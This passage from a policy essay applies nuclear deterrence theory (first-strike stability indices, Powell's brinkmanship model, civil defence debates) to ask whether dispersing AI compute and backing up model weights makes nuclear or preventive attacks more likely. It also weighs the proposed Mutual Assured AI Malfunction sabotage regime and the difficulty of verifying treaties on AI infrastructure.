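(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / *q*.

If retaliation is certain and the victim has no chance of recovery, the prize needed to justify an attack is 101 without resilience and 11 for an attacker with both advantages. In Tan's version, no prize could justify an attack that was certain not to disarm the enemy.

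### Striking first compared with waiting

Waiting is not always safe. In Tan's model of the AGI race, a misaligned system ruins both the state that deploys it and the rival that held back. Both suffer the same loss, *D*, whoever deploys first, so *D* doesn't affect the choice between deploying and waiting, and it deters neither state, however large it is. A leader who thought nuclear war was inevitable might reason the same way about striking first.

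Suppose a leader thinks there is a 60% chance that the enemy is about to attack, and that being struck first would do 100 units of damage. Waiting has an expected loss of 60 units. Striking first has an expected loss of 51, with 1 unit from launching the attack and 50 from an even chance of suffering 100 units of damage, so the leader would do better to strike even with nothing else to gain. If resilience and indifference to lives cut the damage to 10 units in either case, both options would have an expected loss of 6, and the leader would no longer have a reason to strike out of fear alone.

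Resilience reduces what an ambitious government would lose to retaliation if it attacked first. It also gives a frightened government less reason to act quickly on a warning that might be false.

In the late 1980s, analysts at the RAND Corporation developed an index that compares striking first with waiting. In simplified form, it divides each side's cost of striking first by its cost of waiting and being struck, then multiplies the two ratios. An index of 1 means that neither side does better by striking first. The closer the index is to zero, the greater the temptation to strike first.

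Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, judged American and Soviet forces of the time to be reasonably stable. They warned that cutting the number of weapons might reduce stability, which depended more on the types of weapon and how they were based than on the total. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, applied the method to missile defence and concluded that a nationwide defence built by either superpower would generally erode first-strike stability. A more limited defence, meant to stop accidental launches or attacks by smaller countries, might not.

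The arithmetic behind this conclusion is different for AI resilience, although resilience also reduces the damage a country suffers. Suppose 100 warheads would hit a country that waited, and 50 would hit it if it struck first and destroyed half the enemy's weapons. If each warhead does one unit of damage, the ratio of the damage it suffers by striking first to the damage it suffers by waiting is 50 to 100, or 0.5. A shield that can stop 40 warheads makes the ratio 10 to 60, or about 0.17. Backups that halve the damage from every warhead leave it at 0.5, because the damage falls to 25 and 50.

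The shield is more destabilising because it works best against retaliation that a first strike has already weakened. Resilience could have the same effect if a country could rebuild after moderate damage but not after severe damage, for example because severe damage had destroyed its last plant of some essential kind. If the country could repair 90% of the damage from 50 warheads but none of the damage from 100, the ratio of lasting damage would be 5 to 100.

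An index like this one measures only the advantage of striking first. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, Powell (1989) used game theory to show that a crisis can be completely stable even when both sides have this advantage, and concluded that analysts had focused too narrowly on it. A state that expects its enemy to hold back has little reason to start a war just because striking first would be better than striking second.

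### Protection and brinkmanship

A resilient state might make nuclear war more likely without ever planning a first strike, because it could accept more risk in a crisis. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, models brinkmanship as a kind of auction. Neither side can credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it, so they bid by raising the risk of war. The side willing to accept more risk wins, unless war breaks out first, and both sides are exposed to the risk that builds up until one gives in.

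Powell defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of a nuclear strike it would accept if it were sure of winning:

resolve = (value of winning + cost of backing down) / (value of winning + cost of disaster).

Suppose a state values winning at 5, backing down at −5 and disaster at −95. Its resolve is then 10%. If AI reduced the harm from disaster by 36%, as in the first table, its resolve would be about 15%. A 90% reduction would raise it to 69%.

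States usually run less risk than the most they would accept, because they do not know how far the other side will go. In Powell's illustration, a state willing to accept a 10% risk runs a risk of about 1.5%. The danger is greatest when neither side can tell which is more determined. If one is clearly more determined, the other gives way at the start, because it expects to lose and holding out would only add danger.

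Powell uses the model to study an American missile shield in a crisis with a small nuclear state. Without the shield, it may be clear that the small state has more at stake, so the United States stays out. A fairly good shield makes the United States bolder, and it becomes harder to tell which side will give way. This raises the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States, and the risk drops below its original level only when the shield is almost flawless. The chance that a warhead lands also rises at first as the shield improves.

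Powell shows that a government with better defences will press harder even when it knows exactly how good they are, because it expects to do better on average by accepting the extra risk. This doesn't require leaders to overestimate their defences, as the security scholars Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, whom Powell cites, had warned they might.

In Powell's formula, resilience would affect resolve in the same way as a shield that made disaster less damaging by the same amount. In the 60–40 case, restoring AI systems removes 36% of the damage, which is far from complete protection. It could embolden a government enough to confuse its opponent without making the opponent back down. How dangerous this is depends on Powell's assumptions about each side's beliefs, and his curves are illustrations rather than forecasts.

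Resilience is worse than a missile shield for a country's population, because backups do not stop warheads. If a shield stops 80% of warheads but leads its owner to accept three times the risk of war, the expected number of warheads that land still falls by 40%. Backups that led to the same increase in risk would triple the expected number.

### If both sides protect themselves

The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) argued that unequal protection was dangerous because it might convince Soviet leaders that they could attack and survive. It argued that war would become less likely if the United States matched the Soviet programme. The same argument could favour dispersing the American and Chinese AI industries equally well.

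Equal protection on both sides does not necessarily restore the balance, however. Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, points out that the attacker's first strike can avoid the victim's protected cities and hit its weapons. The attacker's own protection reduces the harm from retaliation. If both sides have shelters and missile defences, each may therefore find a first strike more tempting than it did when neither had them. Similarly, hidden backups of the victim's AI models would not protect its missile silos.

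Rothenberg also gives reasons why protection could help. A state whose weapons are reasonably safe and whose people are sheltered can wait out a crisis without firing first. Its threat to retaliate is also more believable. An unprotected state might not retaliate after an attack on its weapons, because the attacker could then destroy its cities with missiles held in reserve. A protected state has less to fear from that second attack, so it has more reason to retaliate.

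For AI, this effect depends on what the attacker can still threaten to destroy. Backups would make a government less afraid of losing its data centres, but it might still give in to save its people.

Each side would probably respond to the other's protection by adding weapons. Rothenberg thinks this would roughly restore the original balance, at great expense and with more destruction if a war began by accident. The result could be different under a treaty that limited offensive weapons but allowed defences, because neither side could then cancel the other's protection by building more missiles. An attacker would expect to lose less and gain less, and would be less sure of the outcome. Rothenberg guesses that deterrence would be stronger overall.

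### Attacking before dispersal is complete

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while the deterrent still works. According to the Heritage Foundation's paper, supporters of mutual assured destruction feared that governments in a crisis would be anxious to fire before an adversary had finished its defensive preparations.

The temptation to strike first depends on how slowly and how secretly a state builds its protection. According to Rothenberg, building slowly and in secret is the worst combination, because the builder gains a long lead and a rival that discovers the project late may think it has to attack at once. If the work is slow but visible, each side can wait to see whether the other has started.

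A state dispersing its AI could copy a model's weights in minutes without anyone noticing, but it would need years to fit out thousands of small sites, which might look like ordinary commercial data centres. A rival could therefore know that dispersal was under way without knowing how far it had got, and might overestimate its progress.

Even so, a rival would have to be very pessimistic to launch a preventive nuclear attack. Suppose that attacking now has an expected loss of 51 units, as before, and would certainly remove the future danger. If a later attack by the resilient state would do 100 units of damage, attacking now is better than doing nothing only if the rival thinks the chance of that later attack is above 51%. But suppose the rival could instead sabotage the project, with an expected loss of 2 units and an even chance of removing the danger. Sabotage would be better than doing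 nothing if the chance of a later attack were above 4%.

Governments have seldom fought preventive wars over new weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union after the Second World War, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. AI might seem more threatening, since a state that fell behind could fear permanent defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that if countries believe AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, they have an incentive to go to war to stop an adversary from getting it. They think this is especially plausible if the adversary cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They also doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination, so a country could start such a war over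 an advantage that did not exist.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping the peace through the threat of sabotage, an arrangement it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task), its rivals would disable the project before it was finished. Knowing this, no state would try. The threat would exist alongside nuclear deterrence, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the major AI powers already face it.

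A rival could start with espionage, then move on to covert sabotage, such as coercing insiders into tampering with a model's weights or hacking chips so that they fail more often. It could then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. If those failed, it could bomb the data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. Finally, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war.

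All this depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to bury their data centres, similar to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers limited missile defence so that each stayed open to retaliation.

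Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) restrains states by keeping their AI projects vulnerable to sabotage by rivals. A government that scattered its compute and hid copies of its models to survive a nuclear second strike would also be escaping that threat, even if it wanted only to protect itself. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of hardening could make a rival fear a bid for dominance.

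One proposal is for states to put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. The United States and the Soviet Union placed missile silos away from big cities for a similar reason. But the lower death toll also makes an attack easier to order. And if a state retaliated with nuclear weapons against remote data centres, it would mostly destroy things that AI might help to restore, as in the 20–80 case above. To cause irreplaceable losses, it would have to strike other targets.

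The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that sabotage would stop a project for long. Developers presumably keep backups, so sabotage might delay them by only a few months, and human saboteurs would become less useful as AI did more of the work and checked for errors. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf support both sides of this argument. A few drones shut down services for more than six months, but most customers moved their work elsewhere.

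The critic's other objection is that governments might not believe the threat even if it were real. For MAIM to work, each government would have to recognise that superintelligence was near and be sure that its rivals recognised it too. It would also have to expect that they would attack, and that the attack would either succeed or escalate into total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is much harder to identify than a nuclear test, so a government could easily persuade itself that a rival's project was not yet dangerous enough to justify an attack.

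The critic thinks firing missiles at a large number of data centres would probably lead to full-scale war. Some states have also deliberately put military targets among civilians, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. The critic still thinks governments should prepare the option of attacking, but doubts that it is the natural state of affairs.

### What might reduce the incentive, and who could check

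A state worried about a resilient rival can make its own weapons harder to destroy. In the 60–40 case, AI restoration lowers the attacker's threshold from 102 to 66. The victim could raise it back to 102 by reducing the attacker's chance of disarming it from 50% to 39%. If the attacker also gave little weight to lives, the victim would have to reduce that chance to about 10%.

A state can make its retaliatory forces more likely to survive an attack without a treaty. Rothenberg thinks that missile defences around silos and airfields strengthen deterrence because they protect the means of retaliation. Kent and colleagues recommend combining any cuts in weapons with better basing for the same reason. The state must still show its rival that the improvement is real, without revealing enough to help the rival defeat it.

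A treaty against resilience would be almost impossible to verify. The ABM Treaty, which originally allowed each superpower two sites with 100 launchers each, could be verified because launchers and their radars are large and sit in the open. A copy of a leading AI model fits on a pocket-sized drive, and no inspector could rule out another hidden copy. A ban on backups would also leave hospitals and power companies more exposed to ordinary accidents. Governments could more plausibly limit large underground data centres, which take years to dig.

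The treaty may be a poor model in any case. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* notes that the United States pursued both nuclear stability and the ability to coerce its rivals, although these goals often conflicted. A government might likewise sign an agreement on AI infrastructure while seeking an advantage the agreement did not cover.

States could instead publish their plans and disperse at a similar pace. Outside observers could check only part of this. Even for Horinger, one of China's largest sites, Cottier and Bye's highest estimate was almost four times their lowest. Inspectors inside the buildings could count the chips, but they would also produce a list of targets. A country with 20 well-hidden sites would not accept inspections, though one with 2,000 separate sites might, because its protection would come mainly from numbers.

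Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were doing. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest letting an AI system examine a site's code and commands and report only whether the site is keeping to the agreement. This could keep the site's secrets from being disclosed, which a human inspector could not guarantee. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust the inspecting system, and either might suspect the other of tampering with it.

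Tan warns that verification could slow a race during development but cause instability near the end, when a state might break out of the agreement and rush to finish. Sharing the winnings could reduce this danger. In Tan's model of the AGI race, promising the loser 40% of the prize raises the threshold for rushing ahead fivefold, and an equal split removes any reason to race. The same principle might discourage a first strike, since a country that expected a share of a rival's wealth would gain less by destroying that rival. For this to work, the loser would have to believe that the winner would still share the prize once nobody could force it to.

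How much a leader cares about human lives had a larger effect in the 60–40 case than AI restoration did, but no inspection could measure it. An agreement to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons would at least exclude AI systems that nobody had managed to train to value human life, but it would not exclude a human ruler who placed no value on it.
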